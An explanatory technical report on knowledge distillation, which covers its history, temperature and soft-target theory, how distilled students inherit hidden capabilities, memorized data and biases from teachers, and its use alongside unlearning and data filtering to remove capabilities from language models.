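# Knowledge distillation as a way to transfer or remove capabilities between neural networks

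## What distillation, capabilities and ablated models are

Knowledge distillation is a machine learning method in which one neural network, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to get a small network that behaves nearly as well as a large one. More recently, researchers have tried using it to leave an ability out of the student. If the teacher behaves as though it lacks an ability, a student that imitates it may actually lack that ability.

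### From an input to probabilities

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Layers of simple arithmetic turn this input into one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. A network that classifies handwritten digits produces ten logits.

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. Suppose a network classifies pictures of digits as 2, 3 or 7, and its logits for one picture are 5, 2 and 1. The probabilities are then 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

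A language model does the same thing with text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 262,000 entries for a family of fairly small models whose weights anyone can download. To write, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again.

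Training sets a network's weights. The starting weights, called the initialization, are usually random numbers but sometimes a copy of another model's weights. The training program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

A language model's first and longest training stage is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, was pretrained on 14 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes training as transforming data into a model, and fine-tuning as transforming a model into another model.

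### What counts as distillation

To distill a teacher, a developer collects a set of inputs (the transfer set), runs them through the teacher, and trains the student to produce the same outputs. This training does not use the teacher's weights directly. Copying the weights would give a network that can do everything the original can, including things the original never shows. A student that starts from random weights has only the teacher's outputs to learn from, but one that starts as a copy of the teacher or of a third model begins with whatever capabilities that model has. The starting point matters a great deal for removing capabilities.

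Distillation is often listed with pruning and quantization, as in *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024), because all three can reduce the computing resources needed to run a model. Pruning removes parameters that contribute little, and quantization stores the weights at lower precision. Both alter an existing network, whereas distillation trains another one.

Distillation differs from ordinary training on human text in its targets. Human text provides one correct next token at each position, such as "cup" after "she poured the tea into the". A teacher can provide a probability for every token in the vocabulary, with a fairly high one for "mug", a low one for "sink" and almost zero for "violin". The student's loss measures how far its own probabilities are from these soft targets.

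In another form of distillation, the teacher writes text and the student learns from it as if a person had written it, without using the teacher's probabilities. According to *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), recent industrial models mainly rely on this method.

Nothing in the definition requires the student to be smaller than the teacher. It usually is, because saving money is usually the point.

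### Where the method came from

Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published the idea of distillation in 2006 under the name "model compression". Ensembles (groups of models whose predictions are averaged) were accurate but slow and large. So they ran unlabelled data through an ensemble and trained one small neural network to reproduce its scores. Some of the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensemble and were often just as accurate.

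In 2014 Jimmy Ba and Caruana used the same method to study whether networks need to be deep. They trained shallow networks, which have very few layers, to mimic deep ones, and reached accuracies that only deep networks had reached before. If a shallow network can mimic a deep one that closely, the function the deep network learned can be expressed without depth, even if depth helped in finding it.

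The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They thought the tendency to equate a network's knowledge with its parameter values had held the approach back, because it makes it hard to see how the knowledge could move into a network of a different shape. They proposed treating knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which any sufficiently flexible network could in principle learn.

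Their best-known experiment used handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained only on the correct labels made 146. When the same small network was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, it made 74 errors, only seven more than the large network. The comparison slightly favors distillation, because the small network with 146 errors used no regularization (measures against overfitting), and some of those measures might have closed part of the gap by themselves.

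In a second experiment, on speech recognition, Hinton and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random initialization. One such network classified 58.9% of short slices of audio correctly, and averaging the predictions of all ten raised this to 61.1%. A student of the same size, distilled from the ten, reached 60.8%, which is most of the improvement from averaging, with only the computation needed to run one network.

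Researchers began distilling language models within a few years. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019) applied the method to BERT, a widely used language model of the time, to produce a smaller, faster model. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes training smaller models on the probability that a larger one gives to each token, and mentions that Google's Gemini 1.5 also used distillation. The method was routine by Gemma 3, where every model learned from a teacher during pretraining and the later instruction-tuning stage also used a large teacher. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining recipe similar to Gemma 3's, which presumably still includes distillation.

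### What a model does and what it could do

For the purposes of this report, a model may be capable of a task even if it fails when asked to do it.

For example, a developer might want a model that has learned both English and Korean to keep only the English. The developer fine-tunes it until it answers every Korean prompt with gibberish, so it scores near zero on any ordinary test of Korean. But the grammar and vocabulary may still be in the weights, and in that case a short round of fine-tuning on Korean text will bring them back. The capability has then only been suppressed, because a model that had truly lost it would learn Korean about as slowly as one that had never been trained on the language.

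Here, "capability" means something a network can do, or can be brought to do with little further training, whether or not it does so by default. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) also distinguish eliciting a latent capability from teaching a new one, and point out that a latent capability can look exactly like an absent one if you compare only demonstrated behaviour.

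There is good evidence that suppression is common. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely altered the abilities a network had learned in pretraining. Typically the network learned a minimal transformation on top of them, which they call a "wrapper", and the hidden ability returned after a few training steps on a task that needed it. They used artificial tasks so that the mechanism would be visible, and fine-tuning may alter abilities more often in large language models.

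Later work on language models supports the same conclusion, however. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, measured how few parameters one has to train to close the performance gap between pretrained models and fully fine-tuned versions. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it, and that is still a tiny fraction of the parameters in a model with billions. It is hard to see how such a small change could hold a new skill, so most of the skill must have been there already.

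Donoway and colleagues propose a way to put a number on this. Go through the fine-tuning examples in order and note the model's loss on each one just before it trains on that example. Then subtract the loss that the finished model has, on average, on fresh examples of the same kind. The sum of these differences over all *n* examples is the excess description length:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) \,\right]$$

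Here $\ell$ is the loss on example *i* (input $x_i$, correct answer $y_i$) with the weights $\theta_{i-1}$ before training on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new data. Loss of this type is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer given the model's predictions, so the total is also in bits. Roughly, the total measures how much usable information the model had to absorb from the examples. If the model already contained this information, its loss drops almost at once and the sum stays small.

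*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that applies this measure to real language models, found that eliciting an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit a large part of the model's best performance. This gap is large enough that the distinction between eliciting and teaching can be useful even though "little further training" has no exact cut-off and any model can learn Korean with enough training on it.

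### Unlearning, and what to compare it with

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose a chosen capability or piece of knowledge. The developer needs a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose (here, Korean documents), and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep (here, English documents). One simple method adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set.

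The Korean example comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, in which Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried it on small language models. They work on unlearning capabilities, and they note that unlearning for privacy means something slightly different. In the privacy case, the retain and forget sets together make up the model's training data, and the aim is a model equivalent to one trained on the retain set alone. For capabilities, the sets are only samples, so they don't have to include every Korean sentence the model was trained on.

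To check whether the Korean is gone, the developer would usually run a relearning test by fine-tuning the model on Korean and measuring how fast the ability returns. A badly chosen learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) can make relearning look slower than it needs to be, so Lee and colleagues try several rates and use the fastest recovery.

The speed of relearning means little unless it is compared with that of an oracle model, which has the same design but was trained from the start without the unwanted material, in this case on English only. If the unlearned model picks up Korean no faster than the oracle does, there is little reason to think that any Korean ability remained. A true oracle is rarely available outside small experiments, because making one means finding all the unwanted material in the pretraining data and then paying to pretrain again.

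An ablated model is a model built to lack one chosen capability or body of knowledge while keeping the rest. The oracle is one example. Unlearning and distillation are attempts to produce a model comparable to the oracle with less compute.

### Why anyone wants an ablated model

The main practical reason for removing a capability is to withhold dangerous knowledge. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor what users ask and block some of it. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and anyone can restore a suppressed capability by fine-tuning the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that fine-tuning undoes existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps or fewer.

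They instead filtered the pretraining data, removing documents that contained terms related to biological threats, and trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on the rest. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of the documents. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing subject, and filtering caused no visible loss in unrelated abilities. The tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. However, the models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

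Privacy law and copyright claims also give developers reasons to remove things from a model, though more often particular people's data or particular works than a skill.

The other major reason is scientific. If two models differ only in whether they learned some subject, researchers can attribute any difference in their behaviour to that subject. O'Brien and colleagues released their models partly so that others could run comparisons like this. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a more ambitious use, in which researchers remove a known theorem from a model, along with its paraphrases and the lemmas that lead to it, and then test whether the model can prove the theorem again when given only basic axioms. Success would show that the model derived the theorem instead of recalling it.

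Yang's paper is a proposal and contains no experiments, and its plan depends heavily on the theorem actually being removed from the model. If the theorem was only suppressed, a successful proof might just be the model recalling what it had already learned. A safety team has the same problem with worse consequences, because someone who downloads the model will try more than ordinary prompts to recover a suppressed capability.

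Suppose the developer suppresses the Korean in the bilingual model and then distills it, using it to teach a new network that starts from random weights. The teacher still has Korean somewhere in its weights, but its outputs no longer show it. Which of the teacher's capabilities does the student learn?

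## Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The soft targets that Hinton and colleagues used contain much more information than the teacher's top prediction. Sometimes this is enough for the student to learn things that don't appear in the transfer set.

### Temperature

A well-trained teacher is usually so confident that most of this extra information is in very small probabilities. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, the teacher gives one picture of a 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 it might be the other way round. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but they are so close to zero that they hardly affect the student's loss.

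Their solution is to divide every logit by a number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the teacher's logit for class *i*. At *T* = 1 this is ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures give flatter probabilities. Suppose the teacher's logits for a picture of a 2 are 5 for "2", 2 for "3" and 0 for "7". The student could then train on any of these targets:

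| Target | "2" | "3" | "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher at *T* = 1 | 0.947 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| Teacher at *T* = 4 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The student learns from the label that the picture is a 2. To match the targets at *T* = 4, it also has to learn how much more this 2 looks like a 3 than like a 7. Raising the temperature changes how heavily the loss penalizes the student for getting the differences between the teacher's logits wrong. It adds no information, since you could work out those differences from either of the teacher's rows.

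### The loss

During training the student computes its own probabilities at the same high temperature, and after training it goes back to *T* = 1. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, T^2\, H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\, H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big), \qquad H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \log b_i$$

The first term compares the student's probabilities *q* with the teacher's soft targets *p*, both at temperature *T*. The second compares the student's ordinary probabilities with the correct label *y*. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, and *H* is the cross-entropy. For a fixed teacher, cross-entropy differs only by a constant from the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so minimizing the cross-entropy also minimizes the KL divergence.

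Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when they gave the label term of the loss considerably less weight than the soft-target term. They kept the label term because a small student usually can't match the soft targets exactly, and it helps if its errors are in the direction of the correct answer.

The factor $T^2$ is there to keep the two parts in proportion. If $z_i$ is the student's logit for class *i*, the slope of the soft-target part (before multiplying by $T^2$) is

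$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}\,(q_i - p_i)$$

The slope determines how far each training step moves the student. Raising the temperature shrinks the slope both by reducing the $1/T$ factor and by flattening the teacher's and student's probabilities, which makes them differ less from each other. Overall, the slope falls roughly as $1/T^2$. Without the correction, going from *T* = 1 to *T* = 4 would weaken the effect of the soft targets about sixteenfold, and the student would learn mostly from the labels.

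Suppose a student has the right logit for "2" in the example above but has swapped the logits for "3" and "7". Its KL divergence from the teacher is about 0.08 at *T* = 1. Raising the temperature to *T* = 4 increases the loss, including the factor $T^2$, to about 0.85, which is about ten times as large.

At very high temperatures the method becomes simpler. When $z/T$ is small, $e^{z/T}$ is close to $1 + z/T$. If there are *N* classes, and both networks' logits average zero on each example, the slope becomes

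$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{N T^2}\,(z_i - v_i)$$

This is the slope of the squared difference between the student's logits and the teacher's, up to a constant. So in this limit the student learns to match the teacher's logits, which is close to what Caruana's group did in 2006.

A student sometimes performs better when its training gives little weight to the teacher's very negative logits. The teacher's ordinary training hardly constrains these logits, so they may be mostly noise, though they may also hold useful information. At lower temperatures they have little influence on the student. In the digit experiments, students with at least 300 units in each hidden layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8. Students with only 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, probably because they lacked the capacity to match the very negative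 logits too.

### Why soft targets help: less noise

Researchers have several theories about why soft targets work better than labels. One starts from the fact that a label often depends partly on chance. Suppose 70% of people would read a smudged digit as a 1 and 30% would read it as a 7. The training set contains only one of those readings, so a student trained on it is trained as if that reading were certain.

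Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, imagine a perfect teacher that outputs the true probabilities, here 0.7 and 0.3. On average the student's loss would be the same as with labels, but it would vary less from one training sample to another. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that this is a direct consequence of the law of total variance:

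$$\mathrm{Var}[\ell] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}(\ell \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example and *x* is the input. The last term comes from the randomness of the label for a given input, and the perfect teacher removes it. If every input had only one possible label, the term would already be zero and soft targets would not provide this benefit.

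Real teachers only estimate the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues therefore bound how far the student's training loss $\tilde{R}$, computed on *N* examples, can be from the loss *R* that the student would have over all possible data:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{R}-R)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[p^t(x)^\top \ell(f(x))\big] \;+\; O\big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p^t(x)-p^*(x)\rVert\big)^2$$

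The teacher's probabilities are $p^t$, the true ones are $p^*$, and $\ell(f(x))$ lists the student's loss for each possible label. The first term shrinks as the transfer set grows. The second depends on the teacher's errors, and more data doesn't reduce it. According to this theory, a good teacher has accurate probabilities, which isn't the same as often getting the top answer right.

Menon and colleagues tested this in several ways. On artificial data, they built teachers with the same accuracy but different degrees of over- or underconfidence, and the teacher with undistorted probabilities produced the best student. They also distilled image classifiers of various depths into an 8-layer student. Teachers became more accurate as they got deeper, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student.

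More recent results also support this. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) compared ordinary teachers with Bayesian ones, which average their predictions over many plausible settings of the weights, which tends to improve their probabilities. When the teacher and student were both ResNet-18, a common image network, using a Bayesian teacher raised the student's accuracy from 73.3% to 76.3%. Accuracy also rose in the other five pairings, by 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points. However, a Bayesian teacher is in effect an ensemble, and ensembles might make good teachers for reasons other than better probabilities.

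Menon and colleagues explain temperature as a correction for overconfident teachers. When they distilled a 32-layer network into a 14-layer one, the teacher's probabilities were most accurate at a temperature of 2, and the student did best at 3. Correcting overconfidence is a sensible reason to flatten the teacher's probabilities, but it doesn't explain why Hinton's method also flattens the student's.

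It is also unclear whether less noise produces a better student in the end or only one that learns faster. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) argue that the student only learns faster. They analysed generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, with a teacher that uses all the input features and a student that uses only some. In this setting, training on labels and training on the teacher's predictions lead to exactly the same student, but training on the predictions involves less random variation along the way. This reduction is larger when the labels are noisier.

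They then trained a small GPT-2 on several sets of web text, both directly and with a medium-sized GPT-2 as the teacher. Distillation reached the same loss in fewer steps on every set, and it saved the most steps on text where the next token was hard to predict. This matches the theory, since unpredictable text has the noisiest labels.

### Why soft targets help: missed features

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, offer a different explanation, the multi-view hypothesis. Many objects have more than one feature that identifies them. Most pictures of cars, for example, show wheels, windows and headlights, any of which is enough to recognize a car. A network trained on labels tends to learn only some of these features, depending on its random initialization. Once those features classify most of the training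 pictures correctly, too little loss remains to make the network learn the others, so it memorizes the remaining pictures one by one. It then does badly on new pictures that lack the features it learned.

Networks with different initializations learn different features, so an ensemble detects more features than a single network does, and its soft targets can teach them to a student. For example, a cat's eyes may look a bit like headlights in a picture. The networks that detect cars by their headlights will then give "car" a noticeable probability, although the label is just "cat". To match the ensemble, the student has to learn to detect headlights, even if detecting wheels would have been enough to predict the labels.

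Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten image classifiers independently and found that they did recognize cars by different features. The hypothesis also fits Hinton's speech experiment, in which a single student kept most of the improvement from averaging ten networks that differed only in initialization. It can also explain why a student sometimes outperforms a teacher of the same size. According to *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022), training a student on a teacher with the same design implicitly combines an ensemble with distillation, because the student has some features from its own initialization and learns others from the teacher. However, the hypothesis is mainly about images and applies only to data in which several features can each identify the same thing.

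Xie and colleagues' result doesn't count against this, because training in their simple models always ends at the best available solution, so a student cannot get stuck with only half of the features. Deep networks can get stuck this way, and both explanations may well be correct for them.

The multi-view hypothesis is more worrying for anyone who wants to keep a capability out of a student because, if it is right, a student can learn what cars look like from the teacher's probabilities on pictures of cats.

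### The missing 3

Hinton and colleagues had seen something similar in 2015. They repeated the digit experiment in which a distilled student made 74 errors on the 10,000 test images, but removed every image of a 3 from the transfer set. The teacher had still trained on all ten digits.

The new student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of 3s, so it classified about 87% of the 3s correctly without ever training on one. Most of the errors occurred because the network's bias for "3", a constant added to that digit's logit regardless of the input, was much too low. It was low because "3" had never been the right answer in training.

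When the researchers raised this one number by 3.5, the total fell to 109 errors, 14 of them on 3s, so the student now recognized 98.6% of the 3s. Errors on the other digits rose from 73 to 95. The researchers also chose the value 3.5 by looking at the test set, which did contain 3s. Still, the student already had nearly all of the ability to recognize 3s, and changing one number was enough to recover it.

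A more extreme version used a transfer set with only 7s and 8s. This student got 47.3% of the test images wrong at first, but 13.2% wrong after Hinton and colleagues lowered its biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6.

The student could do this because every soft target includes a probability for "3". The targets for 2s, 5s and 8s reflect how much each picture resembles a 3, and together they provide much of the information needed to recognize one.

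This may be a particularly easy case because the digits share strokes and curves, so a student could work out what a 3 looks like from related shapes. It would have no similar way to work out an arbitrary fact, such as someone's phone number.

### Random associations

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether a student can learn a teacher's memorized data from soft targets for only part of it. They assigned random classes to random inputs and trained a teacher until it had memorized them all. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft targets for some of the inputs and tested it on the rest. No rule connects the inputs to the classes, so a student trained on labels alone can only guess on inputs it hasn't seen.

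In a small demonstration, students trained on 60% of a set of points on a plane, each belonging to one of 20 classes. Students trained with labels classified about 6% of the held-out points correctly, close to chance, while those trained with soft targets at a temperature of 20 classified about 66% correctly.

In the next experiment, a GPT-2 teacher memorized 6,000 sequences, each made of three random numbers and assigned to one of 1,000 classes at random, so guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Students trained on soft targets for 20% of the sequences classified 21.3% of the others correctly. Accuracy on the remaining sequences rose to 52.4% when students trained on 50% of them, and to 65.2% with 80%. The teacher and students started from pretrained GPT-2 weights, which may have made the transfer easier than from a random start.

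A shared start isn't always necessary, though. In the simplest version of the experiment, the teacher and student are linear classifiers for two classes. Each multiplies its *d* inputs by weights, adds the results to get a logit, and picks the class by the logit's sign. A label gives only that sign, which many sets of weights could produce, but the exact logit gives an equation in the teacher's *d* weights. With *d* independent equations you can solve for all the weights, and the student becomes a copy of the teacher, including everything the teacher memorized.

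A linear teacher can memorize at most about 2*d* random labels. The student needs at least *d* examples to recover them all, so it must train on at least half of what the teacher memorized. With *d* = 1,600, students reached 99% accuracy on held-out associations once the teacher had memorized about 2,000 associations and the student had trained on 80% of them.

When the networks have a hidden layer, the student at first memorizes the soft targets, which already gives it better than chance accuracy on the held-out associations. Once it has enough examples, its accuracy can jump to 100%, because it has found weights that reproduce the teacher's whole function.

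### When the leak stops

Behrens and Zdeborová also tested which part of the soft targets held the information. In networks with 100 classes, they removed every training example of one class. The student's accuracy on held-out members of that class stayed high, just as Hinton's student could recognize 3s. Then they put the examples back and set that class's probability to zero in the soft targets for examples of all the other classes. Accuracy on the class collapsed, while accuracy on the others stayed almost normal. So most of what the student learned about a class came from examples of other classes.

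Setting small probabilities to zero also hurts the transfer. When the student would otherwise have recovered the teacher completely, zeroing just the smallest entry in each soft target seriously reduced accuracy, and zeroing more entries reduced it further. Behrens and Zdeborová make the plausible guess that, in larger systems, the common practice of keeping only the few largest probabilities would prevent students from recovering memorized associations.

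The transfer also fails if the temperature is far too low, which turns the soft targets back into hard labels, or far too high, which makes them uniform. It weakens if the student has too few examples. Even in the best GPT-2 run, the student failed to recover about a third of the held-out sequences. The researchers tried other settings but never got complete recovery with GPT-2.

In another experiment with a less obvious consequence for removing capabilities, they trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. Networks learning this task first memorize the training pairs and discover the general rule only much later, so they stopped training early to get teachers that had memorized their pairs without learning the rule.

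At a temperature of 10, students of these teachers could recover held-out pairs that the teacher had memorized, in some cases all of them. But they did no better than the teacher on pairs it had never trained on, even after five times as much training. At a temperature of 0.1, some students did learn the rule and outperformed their teachers. So a student that closely imitates its teacher can inherit a gap in the teacher's abilities along with what the teacher memorized, even when the student's own data would be enough to fill the gap.

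These results all come from artificial data, and a study of more ordinary data is more reassuring. In *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, Luo et al. (2026) studied "data laundering", where a teacher has trained on a benchmark's test questions and a student may inherit the unfair advantage through distillation. On classification benchmarks, they found that distillation mostly removed the advantage, though some of it remained on a few. On two benchmarks where the student had at first inherited almost none of the advantage, it inherited more when the researchers made the training data less similar to the test data.

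Memorized items don't always leak to the student, but a developer can't rely on leaving a subject out of the transfer set to keep the student from learning it. The student can still learn the subject if the teacher's probabilities reflect it. Some students have learned to recognize digits from a teacher's outputs on random noise.

For a language model, the equivalent would be to distill an English-Korean bilingual teacher on English documents only. The teacher's soft targets would still include a probability for every Korean token at each position. Those probabilities would usually be tiny, and a language is far more complicated than a list of 1,000 classes, so these experiments don't show that the student would learn Korean. But it might still learn some, so it's safer to change the teacher's outputs as well as leaving Korean out of the transfer set.

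### Properties nobody meant to transfer

A teacher's probabilities contain more than facts and skills. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) compared distilled students with students of the same design trained without a teacher. They looked for similarities to the teacher that the training was not meant to produce.

In one experiment, a teacher learned to ignore colour changes by training on images with randomly altered colours. It gave the same answer before and after such a change 92.5% of the time. Its students trained only on images with normal colours. Students without a teacher were consistent 71.3% of the time, and those trained on the teacher's soft targets 82.1%, which closes about half of the gap. When the teacher had not learned to ignore colour, its students were considerably less consistent, so most of the improvement came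 from this particular teacher and not from distillation in general. Hinton's digit student showed a similar effect in 2015. It benefited from its teacher's training on digits shifted by up to two pixels, although its own transfer set contained no shifted images.

The teacher's weaknesses also transfer to the student. Ojha and colleagues used full access to a teacher's weights to make small changes to images that were designed to fool it. The altered images fooled an independently trained student 44.2% of the time and distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. This small difference seems to be specific to the teacher. When they tested another pair of networks with images designed to fool an unrelated network, distilled and independent students did about equally badly.

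Their explanation is a version of the linear argument above. A teacher's probabilities show how far each example is from the boundary between classes, and enough of these distances determine the boundary, even where the student has no examples. To check this in real networks, they trained a teacher on digits with plain, coloured and photographic backgrounds, and distilled it using only the plain ones. On coloured digits, the similarity between the student's boundaries and the teacher's was 0.42 for an independent student and 0.67 for one trained on soft targets, on a scale where 1 is identical.

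Learning from a teacher's probabilities can do harm in ordinary use. Ojha and colleagues trained a student to classify the gender of faces on a racially balanced set of photographs, and it was about equally accurate for every race. They then used the same photographs to distill a teacher into the student. The teacher was more accurate overall but less accurate for one racial group. The student's average accuracy improved, but it improved less for that group.

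How much the student inherits depends on how similar the two networks are. Most of these transfers were between convolutional networks, an older design for images. When the teacher was a transformer and the student was convolutional, the student picked up less of the teacher's insensitivity to colour, and images designed to fool the teacher fooled the student no more often than an independent student. Even between similar networks, the student's answers often differ from the teacher's, so the transfer is usually partial.

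## Distillation from written answers and from the student's own attempts

A language model's next-token probabilities depend on the preceding text, so a developer distilling one has to choose whether people, the teacher or the student will write that text. This choice greatly affects what the student learns.

### Training on the teacher's answers

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, compared two methods for machine translation. The first, word-level distillation, takes a sentence *x* and a human translation *y*, and trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every next word:

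$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{word}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{k} p(k \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log q(k \mid x, y_{<t})$$

As before, *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the student's. The index *k* runs over the vocabulary, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the translation before position *t*. This is the soft-target loss for classifiers, applied at every position. Kim and Rush also tried raising the temperature, but *T* = 1 worked best.

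The second method, sequence-level distillation, aims to match the teacher's probabilities for complete translations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-word sentences. So Kim and Rush replaced the whole distribution with a single translation $\hat{y}$, roughly the one the teacher considers most likely. They found it with beam search, which extends several promising partial translations at once and keeps the best. The loss then becomes

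$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} \approx -\sum_{t} \log q(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

This is the ordinary training loss, with the teacher's translation in place of the human one. You train a teacher, have it translate all the training sentences, and train the student on those translations.

Replacing the teacher's full distribution with its top translation worked better than the word-level method on English to German, even though that translation had only about 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average. Kim and Rush measured quality in BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. A student with 84 million parameters scored 14.7 after ordinary training, 15.4 after word-level distillation and 18.9 after sequence-level distillation. The teacher, with 221 million parameters, scored 19.5 using beam search. The student reached its score without beam search, so it translated about ten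 times as fast as the teacher.

However, the same student was much worse at predicting human translations. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 22.7, compared with 8.2 after ordinary training. It gave its own top translation 16.9% of the probability on average, compared with 0.9% after ordinary training. Kim and Rush suggest that the student does well because it no longer uses parameters to model every possible translation. If so, the method passes on what the teacher would most likely write and loses much of the teacher's variety. Both methods are still in use, and *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, lists them as the two main ways of learning from a teacher's outputs.

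Developers of newer language models usually sample text from the teacher at random instead of searching for its most likely output. Averaged over many samples, the loss equals the full $\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}}$. Each sample provides far less information than the teacher's probabilities would, but the developer needs only the teacher's text. The teacher can therefore be a model that is accessible only through a company's website, or one that splits text into different tokens than the student does.

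### Training on reasoning traces

Many recent models write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step working-out, before their final answer. A student can learn from the trace as well as the answer. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, write the loss in two parts, which in the notation used here are

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log q(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{k} \log q(a_k \mid x, r, a_{<k})$$

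where *r* is the trace and *a* is the answer. A trace often has thousands of tokens and an answer only a few, so nearly all of the training concerns the trace.

Teachers also make mistakes, so developers usually have the teacher attempt each problem several times and keep only the attempts with a correct final answer. This method, called rejection sampling, doesn't check the steps, so an attempt with faulty reasoning stays in the training data if its final answer is correct.

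The best-known example is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 is a very large model that DeepSeek trained mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for getting them right. An intermediate version of R1 wrote traces for mathematics, programming, science and logic problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and factual questions. The roughly 800,000 examples average 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion, far fewer than the trillions of tokens in Gemma 3's pretraining.

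DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing models from the Qwen and Llama families on this data for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning. The results below show the percentage of problems each model solved. AIME is an American mathematics competition, MATH-500 contains easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The results include GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that doesn't write long traces, for comparison.

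| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
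| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, but it was well behind on science and programming.

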